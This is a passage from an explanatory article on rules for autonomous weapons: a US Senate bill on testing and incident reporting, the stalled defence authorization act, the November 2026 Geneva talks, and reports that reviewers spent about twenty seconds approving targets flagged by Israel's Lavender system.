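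Enforcement is another weak point. The committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Kelly's bill would have the office publish test standards within 18 months, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. Those benchmarks could include the time operators need and the errors they catch. The bill sets neither a minimum review time nor an operator-to-vehicle ratio.

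#### The fate of the Senate text

The Senate had not voted on the committee's draft by early December. A motion to begin debate failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The dispute had little to do with autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that Democrats blocked the debate and that their leader cited the war with Iran and overall spending.

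The House version, passed on 22 July, would create a department-wide programme for reporting and correcting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, it also orders updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons. Incident reporting therefore has support in both chambers and may have the best chance of surviving the negotiations.

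In November, Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the act and the defence budget at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a combined bill that might include the act. He was still negotiating and hoped to release the text that weekend, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). It was not yet known which of the six duties, if any, would become law.

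### The talks in Geneva

The international rules are less developed. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. A working draft from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which adds "control" to the American standard of judgment. A person can exercise judgment before launch and have no influence afterward, but control suggests that the person can still affect what the weapon does. But "context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate", and the phrase sets no time or ratio.

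The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A ban on targeting people would outlaw a gun robot that fires at soldiers without an operator's decision, but could still allow a battery that intercepts missiles. US policy has a similar exemption for defence against materiel, but it would require only senior officials' approval for the gun robot.

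Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states supported such rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. According to an Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Russia and the United States took this position because they wanted a freer hand in developing these weapons. Activists blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. Diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report, said some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to procedural rules.

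Decisions under the convention require consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before, in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

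Some observers and former military officials told InfoCom that supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention. They would then not need Russian or American consent, but a treaty that the main producers did not join would not bind the armed forces that are putting the most machines under each operator.

### Twenty seconds of approval

All of these rules rely on a person's judgment, and a recorded approval is weak evidence that anyone exercised it. In April 2024, for example, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The army already knew from a sample that the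 system was wrong about one time in ten.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

A person approved the targets in both accounts, so the army could say that a human was in the loop. If the officers are right, one person working at that pace could approve 180 targets an hour, about 18 of them wrongly marked. Checking that each target was male would catch an error only when the person marked was a woman. If the army is right, the analysts had information of their own and could have caught many more of the errors.

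Whether a review was adequate depends on what the reviewer had to verify as well as how long it took. A drone pilot may recognise a tank in three seconds because the evidence is in the picture. A man's membership of an armed group is rarely visible, so a reviewer has to check where the information came from and whether anything contradicts it, and twenty seconds is hardly enough time to do that.

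Records could help decide between the two accounts by showing how long each review took, which sources the analyst opened and how many targets the analyst rejected. Suppose a sample finds that a system is wrong about 100 people in every 1,000, and reviewers reject ten of those 1,000. Even if all ten rejections were correct, 90 wrongly marked people would remain on the list. A force that kept such figures could learn that its reviewers were missing most of the errors, without having to guess how carefully they had looked.

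Directive 3000.09 would probably not apply to a similar American system, because it excludes software that is not part of a weapon, and a program that only produces a list of people does not fire anything. The directive's requirements for consoles and training would therefore not protect the person at the start of the process, even though a drone crew might later attack someone because of that list. Kelly's bill covers any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon operates, so the Pentagon would have to record target data and operators' actions for the list too, as far as it considered that practicable.
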